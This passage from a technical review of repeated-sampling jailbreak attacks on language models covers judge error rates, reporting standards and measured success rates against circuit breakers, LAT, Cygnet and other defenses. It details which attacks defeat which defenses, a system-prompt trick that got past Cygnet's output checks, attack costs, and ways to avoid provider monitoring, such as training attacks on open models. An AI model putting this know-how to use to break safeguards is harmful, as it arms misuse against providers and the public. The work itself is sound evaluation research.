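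In the barrier model, a wide spread of barriers makes a language model weaker against a few attempts, because some requests are easy, but stronger against many, because a few are extremely hard. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had similar average fitted barriers (2.75 and 3.07), but Llama's spread was more than three times as large, so an attacker would have more trouble with the last few requests on Llama. Biroli adjusted the amount of noise separately for each model, though, so the figures don't rank the two by overall safety.

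In the model, temperature changes the random barriers but not the fixed ones. Its predictions for four new temperatures were several times more accurate than those of a version in which temperature changes both. But the formula can't be right at temperature 0, where it predicts that every attempt fails, because Hughes and colleagues found that best-of-N attacks still worked there.

The studies of these curves used different models and different sources of variation, as the table shows.

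| | What changes between attempts | Models | Shape of the curve | Representation-level defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Random character changes | Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and 4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 3 8B | Power law for most models | Circuit breakers and Cygnet |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Same data | Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B | Power law if enough requests are very hard | None |
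| *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* | Character changes, learned endings or learned rewordings | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini | Power law at large N | None |
| Halder and colleagues | Sampled answers, with or without an adversarial string | Llama and OLMo models, GPT-4.5 | Power law, or exponential under strong attack | None reported |
| Biroli | Mostly random noise in the input vectors | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Exponent that rises with N | None |

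Adding noise to input vectors requires white-box access, so most of the evidence for the barrier model comes from an attack that customers couldn't run. Biroli reports that the model's structure also held for random character changes. The results also depend on an automated judge. People who checked a sample agreed with the main judge on only 14% of the answers it flagged as harmful. A stricter judge gave higher barriers but the same kind of curve.

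Only Hughes and colleagues attacked models with a representation-level defense, and they broke more than half of the requests on each of the two models. The later theories (the power law, the Beta distribution and the barrier model) all give every request some chance of breaking, so they predict a success rate that eventually approaches 100%. They can't represent the possibility that matters most for such a defense, which is that it brings $p$ to exactly zero for some requests and so caps the success rate. Data alone can't confirm that $p$ is zero either. A request that survives 10,000 independent attempts probably has a $p$ below 0.03%, but it could be 0.01%, one in a billion or zero.

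## How judges and reporting choices change the numbers

When each attempt at a request has less than a 0.03% chance of success, the judge may wrongly flag harmless answers more often than the model gives harmful ones. These mistakes hardly matter with one attempt per request, but with thousands they can produce most of the reported success rate, because a single flagged answer is enough for the request to count as broken.

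A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer still appears to give one on a fraction $1-(1-f)^N$ of requests after $N$ attempts at each.

A judge with $f = 0.1\%$ correctly labels 999 of every 1,000 harmless answers, but it still produces a false success on about 10% of requests after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and nearly all of them after 10,000. A real attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would produce the same curve, so the curve alone doesn't show whether the model is weak or the judge is faulty.

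Judges also miss harmful answers. If a judge flags a fraction $t$ of the harmful ones, and the model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, the chance of a flag on any one attempt is

$$q = tp + f(1-p).$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how judge errors bias success rates. Under repeated sampling, a judge that misses a fifth of harmful answers at random only makes the attack appear to need 25% more attempts. False flags distort the results most for the strongest defenses, because they keep $q$ from falling much below $f$, however small $p$ becomes. With $p = 0.01\%$, $t = 80\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$, 1,000 attempts would break about 10% of requests, but the measured rate would be 66%.

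A judge's mistakes are not independent in practice. Judges rarely flag a plain refusal, and some requests produce many ambiguous answers while others produce none. The formula shows the scale of the problem, but an evaluator can't use it to calculate an exact correction from a judge's published error rate.

### Judges compared with people

Published error rates are far higher than 0.1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two collections of answers. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attempts in one collection as successes, and 3.9% in the other. The second collection contains no outright refusals, so its answers are harder to judge than most answers in a best-of-N run.

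*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested five attacks, including best-of-N, on four open models using 100 HarmBench requests. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged answers as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

Four other judges scored the same answers. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly judged only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests. In one comparison, best-of-N initially had the highest success rate of any attack. It had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful).

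The near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that one judge had already flagged. Nobody labeled the rest, which were mostly refusals, so the study doesn't measure how often judges err over a whole run. The paper's precision figures are also inconsistent. It lists 1,437 answers as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but those counts give the reverse percentages.

Some judges undercount harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a dedicated classifier caught 97% of harmful answers, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person labeled 618 answers without seeing the automated grader's verdicts and found 494 breaches, while the grader counted 402. Most of the 618 answers had been difficult for the grader.

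A judge's errors also vary with the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second and misses fewer harmful ones.

This is a particular concern for circuit breakers, because judges disagree about answers that start by complying and then turn into gibberish. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may make judges even less reliable, though they did not test this. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), correcting for human labels lowered success rates most on a circuit-breaker model, which gives the idea some support.

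### Ways to reduce false successes

The most direct remedy is to have people read every flagged answer, as Hughes and colleagues did. To reduce false flags, they also excluded answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that mostly repeated the request, and answers in which the model seemed to be deciphering scrambled text.

If an attack stops at the first flagged answer and a manual reviewer later rejects that answer, the request counts as a failure even though the attack never used its remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues say this explains why success rates leveled off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. A defense that made some requests unbreakable would produce a similar plateau, so evaluators should resume the attack after rejecting a false success.

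A stricter threshold also reduces false positives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the share of expected harmful details it contains. Compared with 600 human labels, this procedure wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

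In a best-of-N test, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false flags is usually worthwhile, because a later attempt can make up for a miss unless the judge always misses that kind of answer. Timm and colleagues' procedure missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity.

Raising the threshold works only if harmful answers tend to score higher than harmless ones. Schwinn and colleagues tested this for a judge called JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how often a random harmful answer outscored a random harmless one. The rate was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have separated harmful answers from harmless ones well.

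Evaluators can also have additional judges check apparent successes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a panel of three models rejudged every apparent success and decided by majority vote. If two judges each wrongly flagged 0.1% of answers independently, requiring both to agree would cut the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts from 63% to 0.1%.

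However, real judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. They had more success collecting several flagged answers per request. If half of flagged answers are truly harmful and errors are independent, a single flagged answer has a 50% chance of being harmful, while with five there is a 97% chance that at least one is.

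Grading severity addresses a different problem, which is that a yes-or-no label treats a vague answer and a detailed plan alike. StrongREJECT's written instructions ask a judge to rate how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) an answer is, each from 1 to 5. The combined score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can report the average score or count answers above a chosen threshold.

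*Depth, Not Breadth* grades each successful answer by whether it gestures at the harmful behavior, describes it in general terms, or gives details that someone could use. The experiment tested SAGE, a defense that asks the model to assess a request before answering it. The attack disguised each request as a code-completion task and made 100 attempts. It succeeded on 67% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15% on Gemma-2-9B. When only answers with usable details counted as successes, the rates were 24%, 8% and 1%.

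### How judges and attempts reorder attacks

The October 2026 study *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a Qwen3-30B model following StrongREJECT's instructions, with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three models except in the last row.

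| | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| Plain requests, 100 answers each (Llama 2 only) | 100 | 80 | 50 |

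Keyword matching and the classifier ranked translation first of the eight attacks, but the Qwen3 judge ranked it last. In a manual check of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they neither refused nor helped. The classifier was not always more lenient than the Qwen3 judge, since it counted no successes for DeepInception. The Qwen3 judge may also be biased, because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts that it ranked highest.

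For the last row, Llama 2 answered each plain request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran it. With one answer per request, the success rate had been zero under all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under keyword matching, 50% under the Qwen3 judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Some of the answers counted as successes under keyword matching were incoherent text containing words from the request.

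In a further test on Vicuna, two attacks swapped rank when the researchers changed how many attempts each could make. At first, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that has the target model repeatedly rephrase the request ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When both attacks were allowed at most five answers per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rephrasing on 16%. Rephrasing also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change. The researchers did not repeat the full runs to measure random variation.

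Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an older comparison, which reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. The Generation Exploitation figure used the best of 392 answers to each request, while the GCG figure used a single answer from its final prompt. A fairer baseline for any repeated attack is the plain request with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request from Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 2.0 and got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study reported 88% for its best attack on the same model, though with a different judge.

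### The mean and the maximum

Researchers often report safety results as a mean over attempts, such as the share of all answers that were harmful. An attacker who can retry gets the maximum, since one harmful answer is enough.

*Depth, Not Breadth* compares SAGE with a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, on Gemma-2-9B. The attack made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. With SAGE, 99.8% of attempts failed, compared with 95.6% with the filter. SAGE looks far safer by this mean, but the number of requests broken, 12 with SAGE and 10 with the filter, differs too little to rank them. The mean rates imply about 23 harmful answers with SAGE and 444 with the filter, so the filter's harmful answers were concentrated on a few requests that broke repeatedly.

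A defense can also lower the average success rate per attempt while barely changing the share of requests that are broken at least once. SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases a request several times and takes a vote, cut the success rate per attempt on Llama-3.1-8B from 50% to 33%. But it lowered the share of requests broken within 100 attempts by only two percentage points.

The maximum is the better measure of what a persistent attacker obtains, but it also accumulates false flags. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, two judges' counts of broken requests differed by as much as 58 out of 100. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of attempts and successes for each request, so that readers can calculate the mean and the success rate at any smaller $N$, and see whether a result depends on one doubtful answer per request.

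Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measure risk in more detail by forcing a model to begin with each of its 100 most likely first tokens and sampling 100 continuations from each. They found prompts for which the most likely first token never led to a harmful answer but a less likely one did at least half the time. A test that samples one answer per prompt could easily record such a prompt as safe. The method requires control over the model's first token, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

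### What a result must state

To make a success rate comparable with others, an evaluator needs to state at least the following conditions:

- The request set, including how the evaluator chose the requests. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering many of its requests would break no reasonable reading of the companies' policies.
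- The number of attempts per request, $N$, and the rule for stopping. The evaluator should also say how many separate searches the attack ran and whether the attempts produced distinct answers.
- The temperature and other sampling settings. Results at temperature 0 alone can hide failures that appear under a service's normal settings.
- The system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and any filters around the model. Hughes and colleagues adjusted the system prompt when they attacked Cygnet, and switched off an optional safety filter for Gemini.
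- The judge, its instructions and its threshold, along with its error rates on answers from the defended model. Error rates from an undefended model may not carry over.
- The over-refusal rate, measured on the same model with the same settings. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends screening requests in a separate step before the model answers, but does not measure how many harmless requests that would block.

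## Measured results of brute force against defended models

Hughes and colleagues ran their best-of-N attack on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues had released. They used their usual 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. The attack broke 52% of the requests, or about 83. On the ordinary Llama model it broke 94%. (They call that model Llama 3 8B in one place and Llama 3.1 8B in another, so the two may not differ only in the defense.)

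Brute force broke the model with circuit breakers on 52% of requests and the ordinary model on all but about one in 17. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the hardest to break of the hosted models in the study, was broken on 50%. By this measure, a short fine-tuning run made a small open model about as resistant as a leading commercial one. But 52% is far above the 1.2% that Zou and colleagues had reported for plain requests.

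The paper by Hughes and colleagues shows the success rate for fewer attempts only as a plotted curve. One of its authors noted on the forum LessWrong that the curve's slope differs slightly from Llama 3's. If so, circuit breakers do a little more than multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs by a fixed factor.

Circuit breakers also change which requests are hard. The rank correlations of request difficulty between the circuit-breaker model and the others were only 0.3 to 0.5, while those between other pairs were typically 0.6 to 0.8. An evaluator who tests only the hardest requests to save money therefore can't safely use an undefended model to pick them.

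### Cygnet and the changed system prompt

Cygnet, Gray Swan's model with circuit breakers and other undisclosed defenses, did much better at first. The standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests, with up to 6,000 attempts at each. Hughes and colleagues then wrote a system prompt that got Cygnet to imitate the request's odd spelling and capitals in its reply. They guessed that a garbled reply might get past any output checks. This prompt raised the success rate to 67%. A figure caption gives 86% for the same experiment without explaining the difference, but the text gives 67% throughout.

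Only the 5% figure is a result for plain brute force. The 67% figure comes from an attack that people designed to get around the defense after studying it, and that attack also requires control of the system prompt. A developer building on a hosted model usually has that control, but a user of a finished chat product doesn't.

About 90% of the Cygnet answers that the automated judge flagged contained a notice that the model had been short-circuited. The defense had interrupted these answers, but only after some harmful information had come out. Hughes and colleagues count such fragments as successes, so the 67% success rate overstates how often someone would have obtained a complete set of instructions. While the experiments were running, Cygnet also began to refuse more often, even when the request was harmless.

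### The June 2026 comparison

A group based mainly at the Technical University of Munich compared many more attacks and defenses in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. The paper introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), an attack that trains a second model to write jailbreaks for a particular target.

IHO builds on Inpainting, an attack from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025). Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the desired answer, the model fills in a prompt that might have led to it. IHO sends these prompts to the target, scores the replies with the StrongREJECT judge, and trains the diffusion model to favor the highest-scoring prompts over the lowest-scoring ones. The updated model then generates new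 prompts, and the cycle repeats. IHO is a black-box attack because it uses only the target's text output.

The IHO evaluation used the 100 harmful behaviors of JailbreakBench, 60 for training and 40 held out. Each attack got 512 answers from the target model per behavior, except one version of PAIR, which got its usual 90. The other version of PAIR ran 512 separate one-round searches, so it never revised a prompt after a failure. GCG had white-box access. The two remaining attacks were AmpleGCG, a model trained to write GCG-style strings, and Jailbreak-R1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks.

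The defended targets include the released circuit-breaker model, a version of Llama-3-8B trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), and a model trained with a related method, continuous adversarial training (CAT). The team describes all three as defenses for Llama 3, but the listed CAT model is a version of Llama 2, so the undefended Llama 3 is not a proper baseline for that model. In two cases the team added a separate detector, PolyGuard, which checks prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a refusal.

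In the first table, a behavior counts as broken if StrongREJECT scored any answer to it above 0.5 out of 1. Each cell gives the percentage of training behaviors broken, then the percentage of held-out behaviors. A dash means the attack can't run on that target.

| Threshold 0.5 | GCG | AmpleGCG | PAIR, 90 | PAIR, 512 | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
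| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 / 97 | 33 / 38 | 95 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 / 100 | 65 / 62 | 97 / 97 | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, detector | – | 5 / 12 | 53 / 53 | 85 / 78 | 85 / 82 | 85 / 90 | 83 / 88 | 98 / 97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 87 / 93 | 10 / 20 | 68 / 77 | 95 / 90 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 93 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
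| Circuit breakers | 7 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 25 / 30 | 48 / 47 | 55 / 55 | 50 / 68 | 83 / 85 | 100 / 100 |
| Circuit breakers, detector | – | 2 / 0 | 13 / 28 | 38 / 45 | 40 / 33 | 45 / 53 | 70 / 68 | 100 / 100 |
| LAT | 48 / 47 | 0 / 0 | 35 / 47 | 68 / 68 | 0 / 0 | 85 / 88 | 80 / 78 | 100 / 100 |
| CAT | 5 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 45 / 47 | 80 / 75 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 93 | 68 / 75 | 100 / 100 |

The team's main results use a stricter threshold of 0.8.

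| Threshold 0.8 | GCG | AmpleGCG | PAIR, 90 | PAIR, 512 | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 / 80 | 8 / 7 | 40 / 47 | 68 / 65 | 45 / 57 | 85 / 78 | 57 / 53 | 88 / 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 / 82 | 23 / 25 | 60 / 57 | 83 / 85 | 50 / 60 | 92 / 88 | 68 / 68 | 87 / 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, detector | – | 0 / 0 | 8 / 10 | 22 / 23 | 10 / 12 | 38 / 55 | 33 / 30 | 55 / 65 |
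| Llama-3-8B | 53 / 60 | 2 / 0 | 19 / 20 | 33 / 40 | 73 / 72 | 72 / 68 | 58 / 50 | 73 / 80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 12 | 5 / 12 | 13 / 17 | 32 / 25 | 62 / 72 |
| Circuit breakers, detector | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 7 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 7 / 10 | 13 / 20 | 35 / 57 |
| LAT | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 10 | 5 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 38 | 17 / 23 | 55 / 45 |
| CAT | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 10 | 15 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 42 / 45 | 12 / 23 | 57 / 53 |

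How well circuit breakers appear to hold up against best-of-N depends largely on the threshold. At 0.5, they cut its success rate from 100% to 55%. At 0.8, they cut it from 73% to 5% on the training behaviors and from 72% to 12% on the others. Most of the successes against circuit breakers at 0.5 are answers that the judge rated as middling. Some may be harmful answers that the circuit breaker cut short, as with Cygnet, and some may not be harmful at all.

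The stricter figures also fit better with the earlier experiment. Hughes and colleagues found a success rate of 52% after manual review with 10,000 attempts, so it would be surprising if 512 attempts were enough for 55%, though the two studies used different requests. Lüdke and colleagues report a best-of-N rate of 77% on the same model. Because results for this one attack on this one defended model range from 5% to 77%, a success rate is only informative alongside the number of attempts, the requests and the judge used.

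Of the two main defenses, circuit breakers held up better against GCG, but LAT held up better against best-of-N. At the lower threshold, GCG broke 7% of the training behaviors on circuit breakers and 48% on LAT, while best-of-N broke 55% on circuit breakers and none on LAT. Lüdke and colleagues found the same reversal, with GCG at 8% on circuit breakers and 20% on LAT, and best-of-N at 77% and 6%. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks would therefore choose the defense that is weaker against the other.

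The detector helped against best-of-N, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no other added defense. At the stricter threshold, it cut that model's rate on the training behaviors from 50% to 10%. Circuit breakers already had a low rate, which fell from 5% to 3%.

IHO broke every behavior on every Llama target at the lower threshold, and between 35% and 72% of behaviors on the defended ones at the stricter threshold. It also had the advantage of training, which the 512 attempts don't include. The configuration lists six cycles and 15,360 training samples for the 60 behaviors, or 256 per behavior. If every cycle uses that many, training takes roughly 1,500 answers per behavior before the test starts. But IHO did about as well on the held-out behaviors, which it hadn't trained on, so an attacker can train once and reuse the result for any number of later requests.

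### Why best-of-N failed against LAT

The IHO paper does not explain why best-of-N scored zero against LAT, but another of its measures suggests a reason. This measure averages the success rate over every number of attempts up to 512 and every threshold from 0 to 1, so even slightly harmful answers raise it. On the training behaviors, best-of-N scored 0.40 against circuit breakers and 0.02 against LAT, which means the LAT model hardly ever gave even a partial answer to a garbled request.

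LAT's best-of-N rate of zero may mean that the defense is working as intended, since random misspellings disturb the same internal vectors that LAT disturbs in training. CAT, which uses a similar idea, also had a best-of-N rate of zero. Attacks that reword the request fluently succeeded far more often. PAIR with 512 searches broke 68% of behaviors on LAT at the lower threshold, and Jailbreak-R1 broke more than 80%.

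Alternatively, the LAT model may refuse any strange-looking text, whatever it asks for. Blanket refusal is a real possibility because, in the comparison by Muhamed and colleagues, a LAT model answered only 20.8% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no over-refusal on a different test. Making the same random changes to harmless requests would help distinguish the two explanations. If the LAT model answered them normally, its resistance would be much more valuable.

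The zero also doesn't rule out a small chance of success. It comes from 51,200 attempts, 512 at each of 100 behaviors. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance could be as high as about 0.006% and still be compatible with no successes. At that rate, 10,000 attempts per behavior would succeed at least once on about 44% of the behaviors. Lüdke and colleagues report 6% for LAT, which suggests that the true rate is above zero, and 2% for MixAT, a third adversarially trained model.

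SAGE, the defense that has a model assess each request before answering, resists some kinds of brute force much better than others. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested it with 100 attempts per request. Random character changes broke 3% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B. Disguising the request as a code-completion task worked 4.7%, 1.8% and 0.2% of the time on the same three models with a single attempt, and 67%, 22% and 15% of the time within 100 attempts, as reported earlier. On Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, the disguise worked 3.2% of the time with one attempt and 22% within 100, while random character changes reached 2%. A low best-of-N success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose an ineffective way to vary the request.

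### What people found in the flagged answers

A member of the IHO team also checked the judge by labeling up to 100 of the answers that had scored above 0.8 for each combination of attack and target. The labeler did not know which attack or defense had produced each answer.

The largest error was for the Inpainting attack on circuit breakers. It had produced only 65 flagged answers, so the annotator read them all. According to StrongREJECT, the attack had broken 36.7% of the 60 behaviors, or 22. According to the annotator, it had broken 11.7%, or seven. The judge had therefore overstated the success rate by 213%. This was at the stricter threshold, so raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. (The main results give 32% for the same attack, so the labeled answers seem to come from a separate run.)

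For attacks with too many flagged answers to read, the team estimated the share $\hat p$ that were truly harmful and corrected the success rate to

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_i}\Big],$$

where $B$ is the number of behaviors and $K_i$ the number of flagged answers for behavior $i$. IHO stayed well ahead of Inpainting after this correction. The formula is generous to an attack that collects many flagged answers. Even if only a fifth of them are harmful, 20 flagged answers make a behavior count as 99% broken. That is too high if the judge keeps making the same mistake about that behavior.

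Because IHO trains on StrongREJECT's scores, it may learn to produce answers that this judge in particular scores highly. The team therefore scored the held-out answers again with HarmBench's judge, also at a threshold of 0.8.

| Held-out behaviors broken | Inpainting, StrongREJECT | IHO, StrongREJECT | Inpainting, HarmBench | IHO, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
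| Circuit breakers | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers, detector | 20% | 57% | 30% | 35% |
| LAT | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| CAT | 23% | 53% | 28% | 53% |

IHO's lead over Inpainting on LAT and CAT is about the same under both judges. On circuit breakers, its lead shrinks from 47 points under StrongREJECT to 10 under the second judge. Training clearly made the attack better at getting high StrongREJECT scores from the circuit-breaker model, but it is less certain how much better the attack became at getting harmful answers. Its 60% success rate under the second judge is still a poor result for the defense.

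The team doesn't report human labels for best-of-N, so the most reliable result for that attack on circuit breakers is still the 52% success rate from Hughes and colleagues, who read every flagged answer.

### What an attack costs

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues estimated the cost of their text attacks on hosted models, including the use of GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the success rate and cost for different numbers of attempts per request.

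| | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64%, $3 | 85%, $32 | 95%, $321 |
| GPT-4o | 49%, $9 | 74%, $87 | 89%, $866 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66%, $13 | 85%, $131 | 92%, $1,311 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41%, $14 | 63%, $135 | 78%, $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18%, $22 | 42%, $217 | 64%, $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11%, $34 | 30%, $343 | 50%, $3,428 |

The paper calls these total costs, which most naturally means the cost for all 159 requests. On that reading, the first 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost about 11 cents for each request they broke. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cost about $2 for each further request broken, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 cost about $34. The reported costs rise in direct proportion to the number of attempts and don't account for stopping once a request has been broken, so the actual cost should be lower.

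For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost. An attacker with a cheaper judge would pay far less, but if it were worse, the attacker would also have to read more useless answers.

Prices have changed since 2024, and circuit breakers are mostly a defense for open models, which people can run on their own hardware. In the IHO study, an Inpainting attempt on the circuit-breaker model took about 1.35 seconds on one A100, a common data-center GPU, including the time to write the prompt, generate the answer and judge it. At that speed, 512 attempts take about 12 minutes and 10,000 take less than four hours. Best-of-N should be slightly faster, because it needs no model to write its prompts.

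The number of attempts is a better basis for comparison than dollars. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested random character changes on undefended models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that, among requests that broke within 100 attempts, the median first success took 11 to 25 attempts. On the circuit-breaker model, 48% of requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The defense therefore greatly increased the number of attempts brute force needed, although almost anyone can afford four hours of GPU time per request.

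An attacker can also succeed in fewer attempts by improving each one. The code disguise needed a median of fewer than two attempts on the same undefended models. On GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues put an optimized prefix in front of each request and matched the results of 6,000 unprefixed attempts in 149, though the longer prompt makes each attempt cost more. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), 54.2% of automated, gradually escalating conversations against the released circuit-breaker model scored as successful, with 20 conversations for each of ten harmful objectives. That percentage counts individual attempts, whereas best-of-N's 52% is the share of requests that succeeded after thousands of attempts.

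Repeated sampling also makes white-box attacks more efficient. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that GCG normally uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate an answer, because it tests a single answer at the end of a long search. They sampled many answers to the prompts from each stage of GCG, PAIR and three other attacks. For the same computation, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, and in some cases it matched the original success rate with a hundredth of the computation. Their four target models included the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. Even with 512 samples, however, the GCG runs in the IHO comparison broke only 7% of the training behaviors on circuit breakers.

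### Rate limits and suspended accounts

These costs exclude the risk of getting caught. A rate limit alone does little to stop brute force, since 10,000 attempts at ten a minute take only 17 hours. Suspending accounts does more, because every failed attempt then puts the attacker's account at risk.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and, independently, leads to a suspension with probability $s$. The chance that an account gets a harmful answer before it is lost, or on the same attempt, is

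$$\frac{p}{p+s-ps}.$$

With $s = 1\%$, an attacker whose attempts work 10% of the time will succeed on about 92% of accounts. If attempts work 0.01% of the time, the attacker will succeed on about 1% of accounts, and so needs around 100 accounts for each success. A defense that makes success rare therefore helps much more on a hosted service that monitors its customers than on a model anyone can download. The formula assumes that the provider's monitoring detects garbled requests, and an attacker with many accounts could spread those requests across them.

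Researchers have run into such monitoring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only open models, and cites as a reason that sending harmful requests to commercial ones often got accounts suspended. OpenAI suspended the IHO team's account during preliminary experiments, even though the team had a research grant for this kind of testing, and the team then decided not to attack Anthropic's models. Hughes and colleagues finished their runs on hosted models in 2024, but several of them worked at Anthropic or had credits from it, so their success doesn't mean that an ordinary customer could have sent over a million harmful requests unnoticed.

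An attacker can avoid most of this exposure by training on an open model, where no provider can notice the attempts. The IHO paper reports attacks on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model, through an API that also screens content, with 128 attempts per behavior. At the stricter threshold, Jailbreak-R1 broke 22.5% of behaviors and Inpainting broke 27.5%. An IHO attacker trained on GLM itself broke 85%, and one trained only on the open Qwen2.5-32B broke 92.5%.

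## Why these defenses slow repeated attacks without stopping them

With up to 10,000 attempts per request, best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests against the circuit-breaker model. The simplest explanation is that the defense lowers the chance of success on each attempt without bringing it to zero. Another is that training covers only some forms of harmful text, and an attacker who keeps changing the form eventually finds one it missed. Or whether the model refuses may depend on random sampling, so the result can change with each attempt.

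Gaps in training and refusal decisions that vary from one sample to the next are both possible reasons why each attempt has a low chance of success. The difference matters to a developer because wider training data could close the gaps but would do little about the variation between samples.

### A lower chance on every attempt

Suppose a defense divides every request's per-attempt success rate by the same number $c$. An attacker then needs about $c$ times as many attempts for the same result. If the undefended model follows the power law $-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$, the defended model follows

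$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = a\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-b} = (a\,c^{\,b})\,N^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ grows, but the exponent $b$, which is the slope on a logarithmic plot, stays the same.

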